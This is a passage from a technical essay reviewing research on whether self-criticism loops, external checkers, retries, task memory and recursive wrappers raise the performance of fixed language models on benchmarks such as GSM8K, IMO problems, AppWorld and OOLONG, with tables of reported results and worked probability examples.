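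*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) introduced RCI, in which a model recursively criticizes and improves its output. In the explicit form, the model writes a critique that goes into the next prompt, while in the implicit form it updates its answer without writing a critique first. The loop can stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the environment signals success.

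*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses separate prompts for the first answer, the feedback and the revision. The paper also applies this method to tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as making a chat reply more engaging or a program faster. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts with a signal from outside the model, such as a lost game. The model writes a summary of what went wrong, and the wrapper adds it to the prompt for the next attempt.

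| Method | Feedback | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| RCI | The model's critique, with the correct answer deciding when to stop | About 7 points on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 15 on CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) |
| Self-Refine | The model's critique | From 44% to 67% of the required concepts included in a writing task |
| Reflexion | Success or failure signals, which the model turns into advice | 22 points on ALFWorld, 20 on HotpotQA and up to 11 on HumanEval |

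### Who decides when to stop

The RCI tests on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, like some versions of Reflexion, used an oracle, a program that ended the revision loop as soon as the model's answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | One call | Revision with the answer key | Revision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
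| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain disappeared without the answer key, and even with it, the critiques may have done very little. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that randomly picked an option it hadn't tried after each wrong answer would go from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with its critiques.

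The evidence that self-criticism failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so the model's two-point fall on CommonSenseQA amounts to four questions. GPT-4 Turbo lost only a point or so on each test. Weaker models lost more, with Llama-2 falling from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look relevant, and a prompt to review the answer can push a model towards one of them.

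Self-Refine's writing task had a different flaw. The model had to use all of the 20 to 30 concepts it was given. The first prompt did not make this clear, but the feedback prompt had the model look for missing concepts. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, a single call covered 82% of the concepts. Adding the Self-Refine loop lowered this to 75%.

These results remove much of the support that Herd drew from RCI. They don't apply to cases where the environment supplies real feedback, such as an error message from a program, and Huang and colleagues recommend using such feedback when it exists.

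### The break-even point

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. Revision spoils a fraction h of the right answers and repairs a fraction g of the wrong ones. Accuracy after revision is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)g

Revision raises accuracy only if g/h is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that were right at first, g is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With an answer key, the model can leave right answers alone, so h is zero and any repair raises accuracy.

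Without the answer key, revision is risky when the starting score is high. At GPT-4's 95.5% on GSM8K, revision raises the score only if the model corrects wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. At 30%, revision raises the score even if the model spoils right answers at twice the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. Self-criticism should therefore help most on hard problems, but the early tests mostly used easy ones.

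### Puzzles with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, chose four types of problem that GPT-4 usually got wrong and that a short program could check. These were the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In graph colouring, the model has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised. There were 100 test problems of each type, and the loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

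| Puzzle | One call | GPT-4 checks itself | Program reports right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts, checked by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four puzzles, even though the low starting scores should have favoured it. This was mainly because GPT-4 kept rejecting correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. Its written critiques of colourings also cited links that did not exist. The exception was Blocksworld, where GPT-4 recognised about 85% of correct plans and self-criticism raised its score by 15 points.

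Stechly and colleagues concluded that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and having a reliable checker. That fits three of the puzzles but not Blocksworld, where accurate criticism helped more than extra attempts. Naming the first error brought the score to 87%, while 15 fresh attempts reached 68% and 25 reached 72%.

Reflection must meet two conditions to add capability. First, revision must fix more answers than it spoils, which requires a good enough judge of what is wrong. Second, a revised answer must be more likely to be right than a fresh attempt at the same problem with the same amount of compute. Reflection met both conditions in Blocksworld when the feedback was accurate. In graph colouring, it met only the first, and only when a program did the judging.

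### Kambhampati's division of labour

Subbarao Kambhampati concludes that, in general, models should propose answers and have them judged by sound external checkers, meaning ones that never accept a wrong answer. He and his colleagues call this arrangement LLM-Modulo and describe it in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024).

Stechly and colleagues question a common reason for trusting self-criticism, that checking an answer is usually easier than finding one. This is true of many algorithms, but they doubt that it carries over to language models, because a model that works mostly by recalling similar text doesn't benefit from a task being mathematically easier. For practical work, they propose using several partial checkers, each covering one requirement, and accepting an answer only when all of them approve it.

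The proposal is good advice where such checkers exist. A proof assistant can check a formal proof, and a simulator can check a plan. But no program can check whether a market report is sound or a dinner menu suits the guests, and Herd had jobs like these in mind. Whether models can judge their own work also depends on the model, and these experiments used GPT-4. Within months, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) claimed the opposite in its title.

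### The ceiling set by a fallible checker

Most practical checkers are useful but make mistakes. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones. Of the 41 accepted answers, 27 are right, or 66%.

If the checker rejects an answer, the wrapper tries again with the same odds, so further attempts can't change that 66%. In general, if the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, the share of accepted answers that are right is

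pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Retries only reduce the chance of ending with no accepted answer at all:

| Attempts allowed | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Ends with a right answer if the checker is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 14% | 30% |
| 5 | 61% | 32% | 83% |
| 10 | 66% | 34% | 97% |
| Unlimited | 66% | 34% | 100% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on programming tasks. They used each HumanEval problem's ordinary tests as the checker, then used a much larger hidden set from HumanEval+ to determine which programs were really correct. One program that had to return the positive numbers from a list wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

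Weaker models wrote more programs that passed without being correct. For several of these models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's score from a single attempt, so no number of retries would let them match that score.

The simple calculation is also too optimistic because problems differ in difficulty. A model soon gets through the easy ones, so later attempts are mostly on hard problems, where more of its answers are wrong. In figures that Stroebl and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of the problems are easy, and the model solves easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. With these figures, a program accepted on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being correct, compared with 58% on the second attempt and 42% on the third.

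Giving up early can therefore be better even if computing is free. When the harm from a hidden bug was set at four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown. Much of the effect came from programming problems that had poor tests, and it was more gradual for some families of models than for others. Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that their results weaken the case Kapoor and others had made for retries as a cheap way to improve accuracy.

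### Checking several times

A stricter checker raises the maximum accuracy of accepted answers, and a wrapper can make its checker stricter by checking each answer several times and accepting it only if it passes every time. In the worked example, if the checker's mistakes are independent, the share of accepted answers that are right rises from 66% with one check to 90% with two and 99.9% with five. But five checks also reject about 41% of right answers, so the model has to produce about 5.6 candidates for each accepted answer, up from 2.4 with one check.

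Independence is a strong assumption when one model does all the checking. If half of the wrong answers that the checker misses on one pass are ones it would miss on every pass, five passes reach only about 72%.

A model's strictness as a checker also depends on its prompt. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) tested combinations of model and prompt on written proofs. At the strict extreme, the checker accepted only 26% of the correct proofs, but 95.5% of the proofs it accepted were correct. At the lenient extreme, it accepted 91% of the correct proofs, but only 32% of those it accepted were correct. The strict checker is much better for a loop that can keep trying, because more attempts can make up for rejecting correct proofs but not for accepting incorrect ones.

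Recent reasoning models still accept many flawed proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 21 research-level proofs. Reading each proof in one pass, the model judged 16 correctly. On average, it accepted 2.3 of the ten flawed proofs and about 8.3 of the 11 sound ones. With a generator that is right 30% of the time, those rates would give a ceiling of 58% on the share of accepted proofs that are sound.

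An agent that checked the proofs step by step judged 18 correctly and accepted none of the flawed ones. This is encouraging evidence that a wrapper can improve a checker, but there were only ten flawed proofs. A checker that accepted one flawed proof in five would catch all ten about 11% of the time.

### Olympiad proofs from a loop

The strongest case for self-criticism comes from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems that require full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model writes, criticises and revises its own proofs. (Yichen Huang is a different person from Jie Huang, who led the 2023 work on self-correction.) The loop had no web search, code or other tools, and worked as follows:

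1. The model writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of getting the final answer, and instructs the model to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. A second call prompts the model to review and improve its work.
3. A verifier call goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It classes each problem as a critical error, which breaks the proof, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to fix anything.
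4. An optional call reviews the report and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution, and the loop returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with a complaint, the prompt encourages it to rewrite the passage more clearly.
6. The wrapper accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times. It rejects a solution that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

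The whole procedure runs several times on each problem until a solution passes. Huang and Yang tried it with three core models and compared the results with those from MathArena, an independent project that tests models on recent competitions. MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one, which human judges then graded.

| Core model | Best of 32 solutions | Problems solved in the loop |
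|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 5 of 6 |
| Grok-4 | 21.4% | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 5 of 6 |

(Huang and Yang give the loop's accuracy as 85.7%. Five problems out of six is 83.3%, and 85.7% would correspond to 36 of the 42 available points.)

The baseline is fairly demanding, since each model had 32 chances. Its results suggest that selecting among independent attempts wasn't enough, either because good proofs were rare or because the models failed to pick them out. Huang and Yang found the quality of a sample of first drafts "pretty low". Revision helps most in conditions like these, where starting accuracy is low and the model can improve a draft more easily than it can write a correct proof from scratch.

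Part of the gain probably came from extra thinking time. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft without finishing the problem. Step 2 gave it a second allowance, and Huang and Yang saw a noticeable improvement after that step, before the verifier ran. Under the theory of computing power, a wrapper should help here because a single call was too short for the problem.

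The paper doesn't report how much compute the loop used in total. An accepted solution requires at least seven calls (a draft, an improvement and five checks), which for Gemini could mean up to 230,000 reasoning tokens. Most solutions must have taken more calls than that, counting revisions and failed runs. Without a total, readers can't tell how the loop would compare with a baseline given the same compute.

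Another complication is that, in the first version of the experiment, Gemini received hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Huang and Yang later removed both hints, changed nothing else, and solved the same problems with more computation. All three models eventually solved Problems 1 to 5 without hints. The hints therefore reduced the computation needed but were not essential, although naming the right method is the sort of help that executive function should provide.

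The loop's own developers also judged its solutions correct, while MathArena's judges graded the baseline. Huang and Yang published the full proofs, so others can check them. GPT-5 came out after the contest and might have seen the problems in training, but the other two models came out before the contest.

MathArena's own test of the loop answers several of these doubts. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after the code's release, so the loop's developers could not have seen the problems. The loop scored 94.5% and the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed them third and 92nd among 434 human contestants. The loop therefore eliminated about seven-eighths of the lost marks. The two systems still didn't have equal budgets, but this comparison is some of the best evidence that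 a self-prompting loop can make a fixed model substantially better at a demanding kind of thinking.

Every model failed Problem 6, about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's proof assumed that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, which is false because one tile can span several rows. Critiques can expose an assumption like this, but someone still has to think of a better approach.

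Huang and Yang describe their verifier as quite reliable, reporting that it seldom missed critical errors and sometimes complained about steps that mathematicians would consider obvious. They did not measure its error rates or run the loop with any stage removed. The experiment therefore shows that the whole loop works, but not how much of its success comes from criticism and how much from longer reasoning and strict selection.

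### Aletheia and research mathematics

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, extended the approach to open problems. Their agent, Aletheia, runs on an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think. It has separate parts for generating, verifying and revising proofs in ordinary language, and makes heavy use of tools. Aletheia produced a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention. The team also tried it on 700 open problems from a database of questions associated with Paul Erdős, and it solved four autonomously.

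FirstProof was harder to game because eleven mathematicians took its ten problems from their own current research. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six within the time limit, according to most of the expert assessors, who disagreed about one of the six. An internal OpenAI model solved about five, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The underlying models differ, so comparing the two scores doesn't show how much Aletheia's loop helped.

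Google DeepMind (2026) provides a closer comparison in a chart of scores on PhD-level exercises. Gemini Deep Think's score rose to about 38% as it used more computing, while the agent Aletheia scored about 46%. The eight-point gap suggests that the agent adds something that more thinking by the model alone did not. The gain could come from the verifier, the reviser or the tools. Separating their effects would require testing a version of Aletheia with the same tools and budget but no verifier, and another that selects among fresh attempts without revising them.

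Systems can also use a checker on hard proofs without a revision step. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Nomos, which achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Nomos generates many solutions in parallel, scores them and consolidates the results, without feeding criticism back for revision. Its model also had extra training, so its success can't be credited to the wrapper alone. DeepSeekMath-V2 went further by training a generator, a verifier and a second verifier to check the first.

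In mathematics, formal verification can also replace the fallible checker. In August 2026, OpenAI released results on ten open problems from a model called Astra. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that all ten came with certificates in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof by fixed rules. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, but no language model has to judge whether the proof is correct.

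## Memory for the task

Task memory can restore information from an earlier call that the current one lacks, such as a dinner guest's allergy. It can also carry lessons from one task to the next, so that the model improves with experience even though its weights don't change. The theory that external memory lets a fixed model compute more is about the first use. Herd's hairbrush example, in which an agent looks up its earlier orders on similar websites, depends on the second.

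### What a wrapper stores

The simplest record is a log of events. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes the virtual town that Herd cited, where each of 25 characters has such a log. Each entry is a sentence about something the character saw or did, with the time of the event and the time the wrapper last retrieved the entry.

Logs soon get long, so wrappers also store conclusions. Two or three times per game day, the town's wrapper gave the model a character's latest 100 entries, prompted it for the main questions those entries could answer, and saved the answers as new entries. With only the log, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, whom he only ever saw in passing, but he chose a woman who shared his interest in research when the conclusions were included.

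Other wrappers store procedures. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft. It saves programs that have worked, such as one for crafting a stone shovel, so that later programs can call them. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores strategies in words. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and the reasoning behind it, and some are warnings drawn from failures.

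### How notes get back into the prompt

Like BabyAGI, Voyager searches its store by similarity. It puts the five programs whose descriptions have embeddings closest to the query into the next prompt. Similarity alone can miss something important, so *Generative Agents* adds up three numbers for each entry:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the wrapper last retrieved the entry. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each new entry. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the entry and the query. The wrapper then rescales each measure so that its lowest value in the store becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.

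Suppose the dinner-party agent has to choose a main course, and its prompt has room for only one of its three notes. The notes' scores, shown below, are invented.

| Note | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guest is allergic to nuts | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Tomato soup is the first appetiser | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three dessert recipes are saved | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

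The allergy note ranks first, so the model plans roast chicken instead of pasta with walnut sauce. Without the importance rating, it would have ranked last.

If the model misread the user's message and stored a note about a shellfish allergy, the scores would be about the same, because none of the three measures whether a note is true. The wrapper would supply the wrong note for the main course, then for the desserts and the grocery list, and each retrieval would make the note count as recent again. A later call that checked the menu against the notes would approve a walnut cake.

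A search can also find only part of what the model needs. When an interviewer asked Tom, one of the town's characters, about a Valentine's Day party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with the host there. The wrapper had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

Some wrappers leave more of the memory management to the model. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) describes the memory files of current coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md, as one application of the principle that an agent manages its own memory.

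### The ablations of 2023

Researchers tested the memory of the virtual town's characters, which ran on GPT-3.5, by interviewing them after two game days. Each of 100 participants watched a replay of one character's life, then ranked answers from the full system, three versions with parts of the memory removed, and a human playing the role. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with a system designed for multiplayer games.

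| Version | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.9 |
| Without conclusions | 26.9 |
| Without conclusions or plans | 25.6 |
| Human playing the role | 23.0 |
| No memory at all | 21.2 |

The plain log of events provided about half of the improvement. But the participants judged whether answers were believable, and a character who denies knowing an acquaintance will score badly even if the model reasons well. The result is good evidence that memory restores lost information, but it provides little evidence about success on tasks.

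Wang, Xie and colleagues measured success by counting the rounds of prompting Voyager needed to reach a goal. They ran each version three times. For the last four goals in the table, they put the agent in a new world with nothing in its inventory and let it keep the programs it had saved in the old one.

| Goal | With saved programs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 | 7 |
| Stone tool | 11 | 9 |
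| Iron tool | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond tool | 102 (one run of three) | Never |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 | 36 (two runs of three) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 | 30 |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 | 27 |
| New world: compass | 18 | 26 |

The saved programs made little difference at first, when the agent had few of them, and helped most in the new world. They also helped a different wrapper, a version of Auto-GPT adapted to Minecraft, which failed all 12 attempts at the new-world goals on its own but succeeded in four of 12 with Voyager's programs. These are real gains from experience, although three runs are very few and the counts leave out the rounds that Voyager spent building its library.

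Voyager made a wooden tool 15.3 times as fast as Auto-GPT, which took 92 rounds. Removing Voyager's library added only one round, so the library is not the main reason for the gain in speed, although the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the gain to it.

### Learning from earlier tasks

*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave models a stream of test questions and a growing page of notes. In one version, a second model call revised the notes after each answer. In another, the wrapper fetched the three most similar earlier questions with the model's answers, and the model updated its notes before attempting the new question. The models could run Python code but never saw the correct answers.

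The largest gain came on the Game of 24. Early in the test, GPT-4o wrote a program that tries every combination of the four numbers, and the program was saved in the notes. GPT-4o then reran it on later puzzles instead of doing the arithmetic by trial and error. For 7, 7, 8 and 11, for example, the program can find 8 × (7 + 7 − 11). GPT-4o scored 99%, compared with 19% with the same instructions but an empty page of notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic itself, and its score rose only from 10% to 14%.

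That empty page is an important control because the fuller instructions raised the score even without notes. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, Claude scored 23.3% with a plain prompt, 36.7% with the fuller instructions and no notes, and 50.0% when notes were added. The notes therefore account for half of the gain, or four questions. The version with notes also scored higher than a majority vote of three answers with the fuller instructions, which scored 33.3%. It used about 1,800 tokens per question, somewhat more than the 1,500 that three such answers would use.

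In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed a wrapper called ACE that builds a longer "playbook". One call attempts a task, another draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into short entries. Ordinary code adds the entries to the playbook and removes near-duplicates. Each entry has counters for how often it has helped or misled the model.

The main test of ACE was AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated applications such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% in a ReAct loop. With a playbook that ACE had built from separate training tasks, the same model averaged 59.4% on the test tasks. It averaged 57.2% when ACE learned only from the results of running the code, without seeing the correct answers. The lessons therefore carried over to new tasks, though these involved the same kinds of applications.

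A playbook is in effect a better prompt, so the baseline should be a tuned prompt too. GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, reached 46.4% when given the same training tasks and their correct answers. ACE scored much higher, and a version without the separate lesson-drawing call or repeated passes through the training tasks kept most of that advantage, averaging 55.1%.

ReasoningBank works with weaker feedback. After each task, a model call judges whether the attempt succeeded, and the wrapper extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. On WebArena, this shortened the runs of all three core models and raised their success rates, by 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

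The table compares each system with the same core model running without stored notes. The Dynamic Cheatsheet rows are for the version that fetches similar questions, and the ACE rows are for playbooks that grew during the test itself.

| System and core model | Test | Without notes | With notes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | Game of 24 | 19.0% | 99.0% | Model's own judgement |
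| Dynamic Cheatsheet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 60.1% | 68.7% | Model's own judgement |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, GPT-4o | MMLU-Pro engineering | 51.6% | 51.2% | Model's own judgement |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | AppWorld | 42.4% | 59.5% | Results of running code |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER (labelling financial reports) | 70.7% | 76.7% | Correct answers |
| ACE, DeepSeek-V3.1 | FiNER | 70.7% | 67.3% | None |
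| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | WebArena | 46.7% | 53.9% | Another model call |

Most of these tests measure only whether lessons carry over between tasks of one kind. Herd's comparison with human memory implies a much more general improvement. However, Ouyang and colleagues also report gains on Mind2Web, which tests how well web agents generalise to varied environments.

Work from 2026 has partly aimed to make this learning more efficient. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise both its notes and its method for building them. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with about a fifth as many practice runs. When notes written by a strong model were put in a weaker model's prompt, they also lost less of their value than notes from earlier methods did.

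The gain is much larger on the MemoryArena benchmark. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with roughly 45% for agents with only a long context window. This figure is second-hand, and the survey's mistake about Voyager is a reason to treat it with caution. MemoryArena's later sessions also depend on earlier ones, so much of the difference may come from restoring information rather than from learning.

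### When memory does harm

The call that decides what to save acts as a checker and can make mistakes, and a wrong note it saves affects every later task that retrieves it. With the model and checker from the earlier worked example on retries, about a third of the saved solutions would be wrong.

The FiNER results fit this. The task is to label items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and the model gets no feedback when a label is wrong. Without the correct answers, ACE's growing playbook lowered the score by 3.4 points. On a second financial test, where the answers are calculations, ACE still raised the score by 11 points without the correct answers, but Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it by five. Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading lessons in the notes. In tests built to study this, they also found that ACE could withstand a fair number of bad lessons and scored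 below the bare model only when every update was adversarial.

Weak models have more trouble because they produce fewer good solutions to save. GPT-4o-mini did worse on the 2024 AIME with either version of Dynamic Cheatsheet than with a plain prompt. Suzgun and colleagues also saw little or inconsistent improvement with the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1, whose solutions were too long and wordy to make useful notes.

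True notes can make results worse if they are irrelevant. GPT-4o's score on engineering questions fell from 53.2% with a plain prompt to 44.0% with the cumulative notes. Including the whole history of earlier questions and answers cut its 2024 AIME score from 20.0% to 13.3%. That is a difference of only two questions, but it agrees with Herd's view that a short, relevant prompt works better. On WebArena, a rival method that stores successful routines slightly lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, from 41.7% to 40.8%. In the virtual town, some characters started having lunch at the bar once they learned that it existed.

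Rewriting can destroy good notes. In one AppWorld run with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote them as a 122-token summary, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes. Suzgun and colleagues saw a similar failure when models replaced old notes with a remark that the previous content was preserved. ACE avoids this by having code add or change individual entries, so that no model call rewrites the whole set of notes.

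### Recursive Language Models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, took the idea of letting the model search for itself much further. Their wrapper starts each question with an empty store, so it learns nothing from earlier questions. Its purpose is to give a model access to an input that is too long to fit in the context window or too long to use well. It works like this:

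1. The wrapper loads the whole input into a Python session as a variable. The model's first prompt contains the question, the length of the input and instructions for using the session, but leaves out the input itself.
2. The model writes code to inspect the input, for example by printing the first few lines or searching for a word. The wrapper runs the code and adds a shortened copy of anything it prints to the next prompt.
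3. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh model call with its own question. The answers go into variables, where later code can use them.
4. The loop continues until the model marks a text or a variable as the final answer. A variable can hold an answer longer than the model could write in one call.

Suppose the input is a list of 1,000 questions, each from a different person, and the task is to list every pair of people who both asked about a place. There are 499,500 possible pairs, far too many to consider one by one. The model can write a loop that sends the questions to a helper in batches to find the ones about places, then form the pairs with ordinary code. If the wrapper instead requires the model to write out each request to a helper, the model could manage only a few.

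At a recursion depth of 0, the model can write code but can't make model calls on the pieces. At a depth of 1, it can make plain model calls on them. At greater depths, each call can open its own Python session and divide its piece further.

The main tests used GPT-5, which has a context window of 272,000 tokens. CodeQA contains questions about large collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus contains questions that require information from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to classify almost every line of the input and combine the results, and OOLONG-Pairs requires it to consider pairs of entries.

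| GPT-5 with | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input length in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| A direct call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Repeated summarising | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive wrapper, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive wrapper, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
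| Recursive wrapper, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

A direct call couldn't work on BrowseComp-Plus because the input didn't fit in the context window. OOLONG-Pairs is more informative because its input takes up about an eighth of GPT-5's context window, yet a direct call scored almost nothing. Summarising didn't help because a summary loses the details that the task depends on. The recursive wrapper scored 58.0, and more attempts at the direct call would hardly have closed that gap. This is one of the clearest cases of a wrapper letting a fixed model do something it can't do in one call.

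Recursion itself explains less of the gain on the other tests. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, did slightly better than the depth-1 wrapper on CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus once the input was in a file that it could search. The gain there seems to come from keeping the input out of the prompt. For GPT-5, model calls on pieces of the input raised the OOLONG score by 20 points and the OOLONG-Pairs score by 14, but added only three or four points on the other two. OOLONG has 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs has 20, so even the larger differences are rough.

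The comparison with summarising is also uneven because, to save money, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used the small GPT-5-nano to write the summaries and the larger GPT-5-mini for the recursive calls. That mismatch doesn't seem to apply to their Qwen3-Coder tests, where the depth-1 wrapper still beat summarising on all four tasks, by 23 points on OOLONG-Pairs and by four to seven on the other three.

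Qwen3-Coder gained less from recursion. Allowing recursive calls on pieces of the input lowered its CodeQA score from 66.0 to 56.0 and raised its OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs scores by about five points each. Deeper recursion often made results worse, because the model made frequent coding errors and each extra session added more opportunities for them. The model also needed a warning in its prompt against making thousands of calls for simple jobs.

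On OOLONG, the depth-1 wrapper with GPT-5 cost an average of $0.43 per task, compared with $0.14 for a direct call. On OOLONG-Pairs, the figures were $0.33 and $0.16. The wrapper was slightly cheaper than a direct call on CodeQA, where it could skip most of the input. The typical run is cheap, but a few runs in which the model has trouble finding an answer raise the average.

The wrapper can also help when the input is short but the problem requires long reasoning. On LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of many dependent parts, it raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. The chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but mathematics fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the prompt included hints on how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and scores in every subject were higher than with a direct call. The model had the storage and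 calls it needed, but it relied on a person's hints to divide the work.

Training may reduce that reliance. Qwen3-8B, a small model that struggled in the wrapper, improved by a median of 28% across the four main tests after training on 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks. Herd's claim doesn't cover this result because training changed the weights. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies trained models, which learn to open a separate context for each subproblem and return only the answer. It studies a different form of recursion, so it doesn't replicate the tests with the Python session.

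## One model in different wrappers on ARC-AGI-3

Task memory should matter most when a model has to learn the task as it goes. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. In 2026, several groups ran the same models on these games in very different wrappers. Some of the resulting gaps in performance are among the largest reported for a fixed model.

### Games without instructions

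The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026 and describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action. A game offers at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. The player gets no instructions on what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, and the first is easy.

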